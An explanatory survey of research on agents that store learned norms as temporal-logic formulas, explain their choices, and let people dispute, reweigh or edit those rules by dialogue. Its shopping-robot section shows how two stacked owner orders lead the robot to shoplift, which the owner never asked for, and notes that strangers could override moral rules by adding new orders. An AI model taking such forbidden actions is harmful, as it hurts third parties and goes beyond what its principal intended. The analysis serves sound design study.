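# Disputing, Reweighing and Repairing an Agent's Learned Temporal-Logic Rules Through Dialogue

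## Rules in temporal logic and what can be disputed about them

A household robot, driverless taxi or software assistant that works among people has to follow rules that nobody wrote down for it in full, such as knocking before entering a bedroom, not talking over someone who is on the phone, and not taking goods from a shop without paying. Researchers call these rules norms. One line of work, much of it from the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, aims to build agents that learn norms from examples or instruction, store each one as a temporal-logic formula, use the formulas to plan, and cite them when asked for a reason.

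Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, want norms that depend on context and that an agent can communicate and learn, ideally from a single instruction. The usual alternative is to infer a numerical reward function from behaviour, but critics say human instructors find the result hard to understand and correct. A person can dispute a rule written as a readable formula. Such disputes repeatedly raise the questions of how far a correction should spread and who is entitled to make it.

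### Traces and four operators

Temporal logic describes runs of behaviour. Cut a run into steps, write down which elementary facts hold at each step, and the resulting sequence is a trace. A vacuum robot's morning might be {vacuum}; {low}; {charge}, where "low" means that the battery is low. Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes the ordinary connectives (not ¬, and ∧, or ∨, if-then →) and adds four operators for time:

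- G, "always". G ¬ovenUnattended: the oven is never on with nobody home.
- F, "eventually". F binsOut: at some point the bins go out.
- X, "next". X lightOff: one step from now the light is off.
- U, "until". ¬eat U handsWashed: no eating until hands are washed, and the washing does have to happen.

The original form of LTL deals with infinite traces. An agent's errands end, so many systems use the finite-trace version, LTLf, which Roy and Huang (2026) define in full in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. People often overlook that in LTLf every "next" statement is false at the last step of a trace, because no next step exists.

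The formula G(low → X charge) means that whenever the battery is low, the robot is charging one step later. The G requires the if-then to hold at every step. Run A is {vacuum}; {low}; {charge}; {vacuum}. Steps one, three and four don't contain "low", so the if-then holds there by default. Step two contains "low" and step three contains "charge", so run A satisfies the formula. Run B is {vacuum}; {low}; {vacuum}; {charge}. It fails at step two because the robot is still vacuuming at step three. With F in place of X, run B satisfies the formula because the robot eventually charges.

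*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) describes two ways of explaining such a verdict and gives a similar battery example. A sufficient reason is a set of observations that guarantees the verdict whatever else happened. In run B, "low" at step two and the absence of "charge" at step three form such a set. A minimal intervention is a minimal set of observations whose change flips the verdict. Run B has two, removing "low" from step two and adding "charge" to step three, so anyone who wants to clear the robot could dispute either observation.

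### Learning a formula from examples

To learn a norm, a program collects traces that people have marked as good, often with some marked as bad, and searches for a formula that the good traces satisfy and the bad ones violate. It usually looks for the smallest such formula. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) gives the standard reason, that people find short formulas easier to read. Its method lets the formula misjudge a set fraction of the examples if that keeps it short.

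Bad runs are often hard to collect because producing them can cause harm, such as a robot injuring a patient. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that the problem is ill-posed with good runs alone. The formula "true" fits every set of good runs and forbids nothing, while the tightest possible model permits only the runs already seen. To avoid both extremes, they search for a model of limited size that permits as little as possible beyond the examples.

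Even a sensible formula from the middle ground has alternatives. Suppose a family shows its robot three good runs, and the robot is considering two rules about bedrooms.

| Run | No entry until a knock: ¬enter U knock | A knock directly before each entry: G(X enter → knock) |
|---|---|---|
| Shown: {knock}; {enter} | satisfied | satisfied |
| Shown: {vacuum}; {knock}; {enter} | satisfied | satisfied |
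| Shown: {knock}; {enter}; {vacuum} | satisfied | satisfied |
| Not shown: {knock}; {enter}; {leave}; {enter} | satisfied | violated |

In the fourth run, the robot comes back for something it forgot. The three demonstrations don't show whether it must knock again. A robot that has learned the first formula will enter without knocking, even if the person inside assumed the second. The fourth run is a distinguishing trace, one that separates two candidate formulas, and some learners ask a person to judge such traces.

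More examples narrow the set of formulas that fit, but never to a single one. Let φ be any formula that fits all the examples, good and bad, and let w be a run that isn't among them. LTLf can describe w exactly, fact by fact up to its last step, with a formula δ. Then φ ∨ δ and φ ∧ ¬δ both fit the examples too, but they disagree about w. A limit on formula size makes the set of candidates finite, though not small. Roy and Huang's learner works with as many as 5.1 million. Preferring the shortest formula breaks ties, but the household may want a different rule.

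In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) tested a learner on a simulated cleaning robot. The demonstrating robot followed G((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". Its three runs were identical because nothing in that world happens by chance. The learner scored each candidate formula on how much better it fitted those runs than random behaviour, and on how few symbols it needed. All twenty searches returned G roomClean and G F roomClean ("the room is always clean" and "the room always gets clean again"). None returned the actual formula, since G F roomClean beat it on both scores. Kasenberg and Scheutz think the simpler formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, as they lead to the same runs in that room. The behaviour could differ in a house where somebody else might clean, because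 a robot could satisfy G F roomClean by waiting for them to do it.

Language models have similar trouble when their rules are English sentences rather than formulas. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed newcomers controlled by language models in a simulated café with a hidden, deliberately arbitrary norm, such as the shape of the queue. Each newcomer had 200 steps to work out the norm, and a red X marked anyone who broke it. The researchers then split each final belief into single rules. Of Claude Opus 5's rules, 43% were spurious, meaning that the real norm neither contained nor implied them, and another 29% restated the task. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's rules, 34% were correct or partly correct. In one case, Opus 5 got the queue right but also added an exit route and some keep-out areas that nobody enforced.

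GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the beliefs, including its own, so the percentages call for some caution. The models' behaviour supports the same conclusion, though. Opus 5, the best of the seven models, finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes on the layout it knew. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of the difficulty is in learning the norm. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found a related fault in a debating community of language models, where newcomers copied the members' incidental habits along with the rule the community enforced. One learned description included the required symbol and, as further requirements, three markers that were only habits. Anyone correcting such an agent has to reject part of a rule and keep the rest.

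### Clashing norms and justifications

Correct norms can still conflict. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, two obligations that cannot both be met imply that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this in their work on norm conflict by letting the agent suspend a norm for a step, with a penalty based on the norm's weight. The agent picks the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty, where violations at each step count 99% as much as those at the step before.

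Their test case is another vacuum robot. The researchers gave a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 200 to avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 to keeping humans from injury. The robot waits for a puddle to evaporate, because three steps with a dirty floor carry a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while the damage from vacuuming up the water carries a penalty of 200. It vacuums up broken glass despite the same penalty for damage. A human has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Other designs add strict priorities, where no number of lesser violations can outweigh a greater one.

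An agent justifies a decision by putting this comparison into words. In Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, the agent answers "why did you do that?" by constructing a run in which it acted differently and comparing it with what actually happened under its rules. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, gives the example of a driver whose friend has a ruptured appendix. The driver runs red lights and mounts a pavement, and explains afterwards that saving a life came before traffic law. Langley says that a system has "justified agency" if it follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms.

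Langley also requires the agent's reasons to be genuine, not plausible stories made up afterwards. This matters when somebody disagrees, because correcting a rule that did not produce the behaviour won't change the behaviour. However, an agent can meet Langley's definition and still be unable to do anything when a listener thinks its justification is wrong.

### Five objections

Suppose a home robot has watched a family for a month and stored the rule G(indoors → ¬shoes), meaning that no one ever wears shoes indoors. A plumber comes in wearing boots, and the robot stops her and cites the rule. She might object in five ways, each of which calls for a different change to the robot.

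She might dispute the facts: "These are clean overshoes, I put them on at the door." She accepts the rule but disputes the trace, which should not contain "shoes" at that step. The robot then has to correct the trace, and perhaps its footwear recognition, but not the formula. An error in one of the demonstrations the robot learned from is worse, because the formula may be a result of that error. Fahim and colleagues allow for such errors during learning by considering, for each recorded run, all the runs that differ from it by at most a set number of facts, and requiring only one of them to fit. Even with two possible facts, two steps and one permitted error, there are five candidate runs.

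Alternatively, the formula may be wrong. She might say, "Nobody here minds shoes. They mind mud on the carpet." If she is right, the robot has misjudged the family on ordinary days too, and needs a different formula, perhaps G(onCarpet → ¬muddy). Her clean boots are a counterexample, a trace on which the stored norm gives the wrong verdict. A counterexample refutes the old formula but doesn't determine the new one, for the same reason that three polite entrances didn't settle the rule about knocking. Her explanation about mud is therefore more useful to the robot than just learning that it was wrong.

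A user can dispute a rule's scope while still accepting the rule in the setting it came from. She might say of a no-shoes rule, "That's for people who live here, not for someone carrying a boiler." The robot then has to limit where the norm applies, but LTL has no separate slot for that limit. It goes into the if-part, as in G((indoors ∧ resident) → ¬shoes), so a change of scope looks like any other edit to the formula. The robot also has to choose whether the exception covers this plumber, all tradespeople, or everyone who doesn't live there, which she never specified. The formula above exempts everyone who doesn't live there. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) separates context from behaviour, in a notation built from predicates rather than temporal operators. Each normative belief pairs a behaviour with a context in which it is permissible or impermissible,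 and norms conflict only where their contexts intersect. An exception can then narrow the context without changing the behaviour.

When she says "There is water coming through your ceiling," she accepts that the rule is real and covers her, but disputes its rank, arguing that the leak matters more. The robot must then change a weight or a priority, and the change will affect every later conflict that involves the same norm. For example, the vacuum robot's owner, tired of repair bills, might raise the weight on damage from 200. If the owner raises it far enough, the robot will leave broken glass on the floor for somebody to step on, which the owner didn't intend.

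Her last option is to deny the robot's standing by saying, "That may be the rule, but it isn't yours to tell me." The robot can keep the formula and go on obeying it, but there has to be a change in whether it may remark on other people's violations, withhold help, tell the owner, or keep quiet. An LTL formula separates runs that satisfy it from runs that violate it, but doesn't specify who may act on the result, so the agent has to represent this permission elsewhere. Li and colleagues open with a new employee at a care home, whom they expect to pick up the unwritten house rules and both comply with and enforce them. They add that a care robot can face the same challenge, though residents who accept a reprimand from a nurse may not accept one from a robot.

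People seldom say which of the five they mean. An owner who tells the robot "You shouldn't have stopped her" could be disputing any of them. If the robot takes this as a remark about overshoes, it will stop the next plumber too. If it takes this as a rejection of the formula and deletes the rule, it will no longer stop the children from walking on the carpet in their football boots.

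## A shopping robot whose rules change in conversation

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, describe a robot whose owner can question its rules, add new ones and remove old ones by talking to it. Their example is a simulated shopping trip. The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The owner wants both but has given the robot enough money for only one. The robot can pick up an item, put it down, buy it or leave the shop, and nothing physically stops it from walking out with goods it hasn't paid for. It starts with two rules:

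- ⟨o⟩.G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)): never leave while holding an item you haven't bought.
- ⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ holding(o)): leave while holding as many items as possible.

The rule against shoplifting has priority 1 and the shopping rule has priority 0, so no number of missing items can justify a theft. Numerical weights matter only between rules of equal priority, so they don't affect this choice. The robot picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves without the watch.

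### Counting violations item by item

Both formulas are written in violation enumeration language (VEL), the group's extension of LTL. LTL needs a separate elementary fact for each item, such as "holdingWatch", while VEL has predicates like holding(o) that apply to any object. VEL also has the quantifiers "for every" (∀) and "for some" (∃), and costly variables, written ⟨o⟩. When a rule has a costly variable, the robot counts the objects for which the rule fails. Leaving with only the glasses breaks the shopping rule once and leaving empty-handed breaks it twice, so the robot buys something.

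If the shopping rule used ∀ in place of the costly variable, it would be all or nothing. The robot can't get both items honestly, so it would break the rule once whatever it did, and would have no reason to buy the glasses. The owner can't hear this difference, because the robot puts both kinds of rule into English the same way, as a duty to leave the store "while holding everything". Kasenberg and colleagues chose this in their companion paper on justifications because wording such as "as little as possible" would make the sentences needlessly complex.

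The rest of the translation follows fixed steps. For the shoplifting rule, the program moves the "not" to the front, makes "leave" the main verb because it is an action, and attaches the other facts as clauses. This produces "leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought", and the program then adds "I must not".

### How the robot answers "why"

*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes the algorithm that produces the robot's justifications. The program rewrites a question as "Why ψ?", where ψ is a formula the person believes is true of the robot's trace. It then takes up to three steps.

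1. It checks whether ψ really is true of the trace. If the owner asks "Why didn't you buy anything?", the robot replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether any possible run would make ψ false. If the owner asks "Why didn't you buy everything?", the robot replies that this was impossible, since it couldn't afford both.
3. If such a run exists, the program adds ¬ψ to the rules with a priority above all the others, and plans again. This produces the run that best follows the robot's rules among those in which ψ is false. The program compares its violations with those of the actual run.

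The owner's question "Why did you not leave the store while holding everything?" reaches step three because the robot can leave with both items if it steals. In the alternative run, the robot picks up the glasses and the watch, buys the watch, and leaves. It pays for one item because the costly variable would count two thefts if it paid for neither.

| Run | Thefts (priority 1) | Missing items (priority 0) |
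|---|---|---|
| Actual: buys the glasses and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| Alternative: takes both, buys only the watch | 1 | 0 |

The program compares the higher priority first, so the theft decides the comparison. The robot answers that it could have left with everything, but that this "would have broken more important rules". The owner can ask how it would have done that, which rules it would have broken, and why that would have been worse. Some answers give less support to the robot's choice. When the owner asks why it bought the glasses, the alternative run buys the watch instead, and both runs leave one item behind. The robot then answers that the alternative would not have broken more important rules.

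These justifications come close to meeting Langley's requirement that the robot's reasons be the ones that produced its behaviour, because the same planner and rules produce both the original decision and the alternative. However, the algorithm requires a deterministic world. If an item might be out of stock, one decision could lead to many alternative runs, and Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how a robot should explain a bad result that was mostly due to chance.

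For each violation, the algorithm also finds a smallest set of facts that proves it. In the alternative run, these facts are that at one step the robot has left the store, is holding the glasses and hasn't bought them. The spoken answers leave these facts out, though an owner who had already paid for the glasses by phone would want to dispute the third. She couldn't correct it even if the answers included it, because the system assumes that the robot has perfect knowledge of its surroundings and its own trace.

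### How readers rated the justifications

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the robot's answers on readers. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and got usable data from 89, whose average age was 35. Each person read five written dialogues between a human and the robot, in one of three versions. The first version used the system's actual answers. The second had vague answers that the researchers wrote by hand, such as "The alternative was impossible", which didn't mention the robot's particular rules. The third had the same content as the first but inserted the formulas almost unchanged, so that the robot talked about a rule to "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

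After each dialogue, the readers used a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" to rate three statements: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it makes decisions, and that they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way. The system's own answers got the best ratings on all three. The second column below gives the share of the variation in ratings associated with the version people read, and the last two give the p-values for comparing the system's answers with each alternative.

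| Rating | Share of variation | Against vague answers | Against raw formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the message | 25% | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Understood the decisions | 28% | p = .001 | p < .001 |
| Trusted the robot with norms | 12% | p = .060 | p = .004 |

The gain in trust over the vague answers just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The 2019 paper counts its hypothesis about trust as confirmed, but the group's 2020 paper more accurately reports that the system beat one of the two alternatives on trust. Full reasons in near-verbatim logic were rated poorly, not significantly better than vague answers, so these readers seem to have needed the translation into ordinary English. This is relevant to the argument that people can dispute temporal-logic rules because they can read them.

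Readers rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict the robot's next decision. Kasenberg and colleagues also caution that the study doesn't support the explanation algorithm itself, because all three versions used it and differed mainly in wording. The most important limitation for disputes is that the dialogues contained only questions. No participant added, removed or objected to a rule, so the study didn't test whether people could correct the robot. The evidence that they can consists of demonstration dialogues.

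### From a sentence to a changed rule

The owner changes the rules with set phrases.

| Phrase | Effect |
|---|---|
| "You must", "you should", "you have to" | Adds a duty |
| "You mustn't", "you shouldn't", "you can't" | Adds a prohibition |
| "You don't have to", "you can not" | Removes a duty |
| "You may", "you can" | Removes a prohibition |
| "Suppose", "let's say" | Tries out a change without adopting it |
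| "Make it so" | Adopts the change just tried |

"You can't leave the store" forbids the robot from leaving, whereas "you can not leave the store" removes a duty to leave.

In one demonstration, the owner says, "You must not leave the store." A parser turns the sentence into predicates, and a further step converts those into G¬leave. The program adds this formula to the rules, and the robot replies, "Okay." When the owner asks for its rules, it lists three. When she asks which ones it broke, it lists two violations, leaving without the watch and leaving at all. The rule against leaving didn't exist when the robot walked out, but the program checks the finished trace against the current rules, regardless of when each was added.

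When the owner then says "You may leave the store," the program deletes G¬leave, and the robot is back to its original two rules. The program doesn't store the permission, so if she later forbids leaving again, the new prohibition applies in full.

The planner handles a broad range of VEL, but the owner can talk about only a small part of it. A spoken rule must have exactly one temporal operator, G or F, applied to facts joined by "and". A "not" can apply to any of the facts or to the whole group, and each fact can involve at most one object. This covers many everyday prohibitions, including the no-shoes rule that stopped the plumber, if it is rewritten as G¬(indoors ∧ shoes). Neither of the two rules about knocking fits, because one needs "until" and the other needs "next". A larger fragment would be harder to put into words, and Kasenberg and colleagues doubt that every VEL formula has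 a coherent English equivalent.

"Suppose" lets the owner see the effects of a change before adopting it. In the demonstration she says "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." The program sets the shopping rule aside and plans the trip again with only the rule against shoplifting. When she asks what it would have done, the robot answers that it would have left the store and wouldn't have broken any rules. An owner who only meant that the watch wasn't important would learn from this answer that the robot would have come home with nothing. The owner in the demonstration says "Make it so" anyway, which adopts the change but doesn't alter the completed trip.

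None of the demonstrations includes a second trip. When the owner actually changes a rule, only the list of rules and violations visibly changes. The robot behaves differently only in the hypothetical runs, although the planner would use the new rules the next time it planned.

### Two harmless orders that lead to a theft

A new rule automatically outranks all the old ones. An order therefore works like step three of a why-answer, where the program ranks a formula above every other rule and plans again, except that the order stays in force. This default makes sense when somebody is correcting a mistake, since people usually want their latest instruction to count, but it also ranks the new rule above the one against shoplifting.

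Suppose the owner is disappointed to get the glasses. Before the next trip, with money for one item again, she says "You must leave the store while holding the watch." This order gets priority 2, and the robot can obey it honestly by buying the watch. Then she changes her mind and says "You must leave the store while holding the glasses." She means this order to replace the last one, but the program keeps both and gives the new one priority 3.

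| Run | Glasses order (3) | Watch order (2) | Thefts (1) | Missing items (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys only the glasses | met | broken | 0 | 1 |
| Buys only the watch | broken | met | 0 | 1 |
| Takes both, pays for one | met | met | 1 | 0 |

The robot chooses the third run because it meets both orders, both of which outrank the rule against shoplifting. It therefore steals, although its owner never asked it to. If she asks why, it can truthfully answer that avoiding the theft would have broken a more important rule.

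Kasenberg and colleagues recognise that their default may need to change. They suggest that the robot could show what it would do with a new rule at different priorities and ask which result is best. That would warn this owner about the theft, but no priority for the glasses order would make the robot buy only the glasses. If she puts the order anywhere above the shoplifting rule, the robot steals, and if she puts it below, the robot buys the watch. The watch order already outranks the shoplifting rule, so the robot always ranks taking both items above buying only the glasses. The ranking went wrong when she gave her first order, but the robot's behaviour didn't reveal it then.

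She can still repair the rules by talking. If she says "You don't have to leave the store while holding the watch", the robot drops the first order and then buys the glasses. She could also delete the rule against shoplifting and immediately restate it, which would make it the newest rule and therefore the highest-ranked. The interface has no other way to raise a rule's rank. Both repairs depend on her noticing the problem. If she had begun the second order with "Suppose you had to" and asked which rules the robot would have broken, she would have learned about the theft before adopting the order.

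*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* takes a separate approach, in which the outcome depends on which norm is more specific as well as which is more recent.

### All of a rule or none of it

To remove a rule, the owner has to specify it exactly. Suppose she has paid for the watch by phone and tells the robot, "You may leave the store while holding the watch." She wants an exception to the rule against shoplifting, but that rule covers any unpaid item and doesn't mention the watch, so the robot finds no matching rule to remove.

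The owner could get her exception by deleting the whole shoplifting rule, which requires repeating its full content, and then forbidding the robot to leave with unpaid glasses. The new rule would protect the glasses but nothing else the shop might stock later. A removal request either deletes an entire rule or does nothing, so the owner must work out any narrower change herself. Kasenberg and colleagues propose that a later version could accept approximate matches or ask which rule the person means. A clarifying question would help her find the shoplifting rule, but she would still need a way to keep most of it. Deleting a rule may also change nothing if the remaining rules imply it.

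The program also accepts rule changes from anyone who speaks to it. Kasenberg and colleagues note that users could be malicious, and suggest letting only trusted people remove norms and perhaps making some moral norms irremovable. Restricting removal alone would be a weak safeguard as long as the newest rule takes priority, because a stranger who couldn't delete the rule against shoplifting could still override it by adding a new "you must" rule.

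### Given rules and later versions

The researchers supplied the robot's two starting rules as formulas, so the robot did not learn them. In the story, the shopping rule comes from the owner. Rules that she adds with "you must" are learned from instruction, but only in a limited sense, because the program converts her sentence into a formula and infers nothing further.

Kasenberg argues in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* that agents must learn norms from both instruction and observation, because people may have too many norms to program in advance and because norms vary between cultures and over time. In slides for a talk on the 2020 paper, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz list correcting an agent's objectives as one of their long-term goals. For the learning, they refer to the earlier work by Kasenberg and Scheutz on the simulated cleaning robot.

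Connecting that learner to this dialogue system would take extra work. An owner could discuss one of the two formulas the learner returned, G roomClean. The other, G F roomClean, has an F inside a G, so it falls outside the part of VEL that the dialogue can handle. The 2020 planner excludes it too, because no finite trace can show whether something will keep happening forever. If the robot learned this rule, the owner couldn't hear it in English or remove it by speaking.

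The same group's 2020 paper gives the full explanation algorithm and a public code repository. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, present the dialogues as part of DIARC, the group's software architecture for robots, and describe adding and removing rules as a way for people to correct the robot's behaviour directly. They also acknowledge that people must phrase their sentences in very specific ways, and that the system would work poorly for anyone who didn't know the accepted forms. The robot doesn't model what the person knows or why she is asking, and it never starts a conversation, so unless she asks, it can't tell her that her latest order has made theft acceptable.

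Frequent corrections would also slow the robot down. For each rule, the planner builds a small state machine that tracks whether the robot has satisfied or broken it, and plans over combinations of the machines' states. If each machine has two states, ten extra rules can multiply the number of combinations by 1,024 (2¹⁰). Kasenberg and colleagues report that running time grows exponentially with the number of rules, and the slides call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains".

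## A taxi that must rank safety against duty

A passenger asks a taxi to head east towards a hotel. A hurricane has arrived, so the taxi drives west towards a shelter, and the passenger demands an explanation. Neufeld and van Berkel (2026), in *Normative Narrator*, use this example to demonstrate a program that restricts what a learning agent may do and explains the result. The passenger may agree that taxis should deliver people and should seek safety in an emergency, but still object to the second rule taking priority. Unlike the shopping robot, which ranked a new rule by its age, the taxi counts violations first and uses a ranking only to break ties.

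The taxi lives in a small simulated maze and learned to drive by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a reward for correct drop-offs. The narrator is a separate module that the taxi consults at every step. Its rules aren't written in temporal logic. They form a deontic answer set program, a list of if-then rules with operators for obligation and prohibition, and a solver applies them to one state and one action at a time. Some of the rules only classify things. A hurricane counts as an emergency, the shelter counts as a safe place, and so does home if there is no risk of flooding. The others tell the taxi what to do:

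- With a passenger aboard, be at the destination. Failing that, move towards it. These two norms promote the value Duty.
- In an emergency, be at a safe place. Failing that, move towards one. These promote Safety.
- In an emergency, the taxi may be away from its destination. This permission cancels the obligation to be there.

For each available action, the narrator counts the obligations and prohibitions that the action would violate, weighting all violations equally, and passes on only the actions with the fewest. If several actions remain and all of them violate something, a second program compares the values behind the violated norms and keeps the actions that respect the higher value. The taxi then chooses among the remaining actions by expected reward. The narrator can also work during training, when it lets the taxi choose freely but subtracts a penalty for any action the filter would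 have blocked.

The explanation has two parts. The first gives the reasons for and against each action, including the facts, the obligations in force and the number of violations. Driving west has three violations because the taxi isn't yet at a safe place, isn't at the destination and isn't moving towards it. The second part explains why the case for the other actions wasn't good enough. It traces the rules that applied, using sentences that the rules' writer attached to them, such as "Taxi must be at a safe place because of emergency". If values decided the choice, it also compares them: driving east promotes Duty but opposes Safety, which ranks higher, so the taxi should avoid east. The passenger can therefore see the ranking but can dispute it only by editing the program, since the narrator answers queries and doesn't take objections. Neufeld and van Berkel didn't test the explanations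 on readers.

### When reversing the ranking changes nothing

To produce that explanation, Neufeld and van Berkel removed the permission to be away from the destination. Driving west, east or north then violates three norms, so the ranking of values determines the choice. With the permission in place, the two Duty norms don't apply during the hurricane. Driving west violates one norm, because the taxi isn't at the shelter yet, and driving east violates two, because the taxi is also going the wrong way. The filter therefore leaves only west, and the ranking isn't used. Suppose the passenger can edit the program and puts Duty above Safety.

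| Permission to be away from the destination | Higher value | Where the taxi goes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Safety | West |
| Kept | Duty | West |
| Removed | Safety | West |
| Removed | Duty | East or north |

The passenger has to both reverse the ranking and remove the permission, because neither edit has any effect by itself. The taxi's behaviour after the first edit would not show that a second was needed.

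The number of violations can also override a highly ranked value. Suppose the permission is removed, Safety is ranked first again, and the taxi's owner adds a norm against leaving the route the passenger chose. West now has four violations and east still has three, so the filter discards west before comparing values, and the taxi drives into the hurricane. The owner only wanted to discourage detours, but each extra norm on one side of a conflict gives that side more weight in the count.

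Neufeld and van Berkel measured the supervised taxi's performance with the permission in place. They trained the taxi for two million steps and then ran 100 episodes with and without the narrator.

| | Without narrator | With narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Average violations: be at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Average violations: move towards safety | 6.97 | 0.00 |
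| Average violations: be at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Average violations: move towards the destination | 0.39 | 0.00 |

Deliveries fell because the taxi sometimes waited so long at a safe place that the episode ended. The supervised taxi never went the wrong way, but it violated the norm about being at the destination more than twice as often. Total violations fell from 20.03 to 14.22, which looks like a clear improvement if all violations matter equally. However, violations of the two Safety norms fell by 9.00 while violations of the two Duty norms rose by 3.19. If a Duty violation is worse than about 2.8 Safety violations (9.00 ÷ 3.19), the taxi without the narrator is preferable, even ignoring the drop in deliveries.

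### Weights and a planner that looks ahead

Kasenberg and Scheutz build such exchange rates into the agent. Their vacuum robot, which can suspend a norm for a step at the cost of its weight, plans in three steps:

1. It turns each LTL norm into an automaton, a state machine like those in the shopping robot's planner. Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for that step.
2. It combines the automata with a model of the world, including the probabilities of chance events, and finds the regions in which it can go on satisfying the norms forever, apart from the steps it suspends.
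3. It computes which actions lead to those regions, and behave best within them, at the lowest expected violation cost. The cost of a run is Σ 0.99ᵗ·Wₜ, where Wₜ is the total weight of the norms suspended at step t.

As events unfold, the robot also reconsiders which past steps it should treat as suspended. Because it adds up penalties over the whole future, it can accept a small violation now to avoid a larger one later, whereas the taxi's filter evaluates only the current action. Neufeld and van Berkel want future explanations to cover agents that have learned to violate a norm to commit fewer violations later.

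One of the vacuum robot's tests adds a norm with weight 5 against talking to people while they are speaking. There is broken glass on the floor, and a human is on the phone in the other room. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. The robot can instead warn the human and leave the glass. Reaching the human takes one step, and the call has an 80% chance of still going on, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The permanently dirty floor adds 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call.

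Under the same sum, weights can come close to a strict priority. The penalty for violating a norm forever is only 100 times its weight, so a norm that weighs more than 100 times as much as another wins any conflict in which its own violation would be immediate. Avoiding damage, with a weight of 200, therefore outranks keeping the floors clean, with a weight of 1. But later damage counts for less, and after 69 steps its penalty falls below 100, which is the penalty for leaving the floors dirty forever. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this discounting of future wrongs debatable.

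*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) points out that some orderings need no tuning because they hold for any positive weights. When one norm specifies what to do after violating another, violating both always carries a larger penalty than violating only the first. For example, a taxi that isn't at the shelter does worse by driving away from it than towards it, other things being equal. The paper also gives more specific norms higher weights so that they outweigh general ones, and warns that somebody has to choose the weights carefully once several norms interact.

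### Where the choice flips

Consider a taxi that plans with two weighted norms. Each step outdoors in the hurricane adds a penalty of s, and each step by which the passenger is late adds a penalty of d. To keep the arithmetic simple, we add these penalties without discounting later steps. If the taxi goes to the shelter first, the passenger arrives 12 steps late, but nobody spends any time in the hurricane. If it goes to the hotel first, the passenger is on time but spends 4 steps in the hurricane. The total penalty is 12d for going to the shelter first and 4s for going to the hotel first, so the taxi chooses the shelter when 4s > 12d, that is, when s/d > 3.

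With s = 2 and d = 1, the costs are 12 for the shelter and 8 for the hotel, so the taxi drives to the hotel. The passenger says that safety should have taken priority. The taxi can infer only that s/d should be greater than 3, which ratios of 4 and 400 both satisfy. In the next hurricane, the hotel is closer and going there first means just one step of exposure, so the choice flips at a ratio of 12. A taxi that raised its ratio to 4 will go to the hotel, while one that raised it to 400 will go to the shelter. The passenger hasn't said which is right. If she would have preferred the hotel this time, the ratio must be between 3 and 12, and further answers can narrow that range.

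Setting a strict priority only requires deciding whether safety or duty ranks higher. If safety does, the taxi goes to the shelter no matter how brief the exposure or how long the delay, even when the passenger would happily get wet for a minute.

The flip point also depends on what counts as one violation. The last two rows below put two passengers in the taxi.

| What counts as one violation | Shelter first | Hotel first | Shelter wins if s/d exceeds |
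|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 12d | 4s | 3 |
| Each episode, however many steps | d | s | 1 |
| Each step, with lateness counted per passenger | 24d | 4s | 6 |
| Each step, with both norms counted per passenger | 24d | 8s | 3 |

At a ratio of 2, the taxi goes to the hotel if it counts steps and to the shelter if it counts episodes. A programmer can therefore reverse the taxi's apparent priorities by changing what it counts, without changing any weights. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of tests for driverless cars, describes a similar choice for rules about keeping clear of other vehicles. Its default score is the worst shortfall in distance during a run, which favours runs with no extreme violation. An alternative adds up all the shortfalls, which penalises a car that is continually a little too close.

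Chang and colleagues also turn priorities into weights. An objective gets the weight 2ᵐ, where m is the number of objectives that rank below it. With four objectives in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so violating the top one is worse than violating all the others together (4 + 2 + 1 = 7). This works because the score counts each objective at most once per run. The formula gives the taxi's two norms weights of 2 and 1, and with those weights, counting every step sends the taxi to the hotel.

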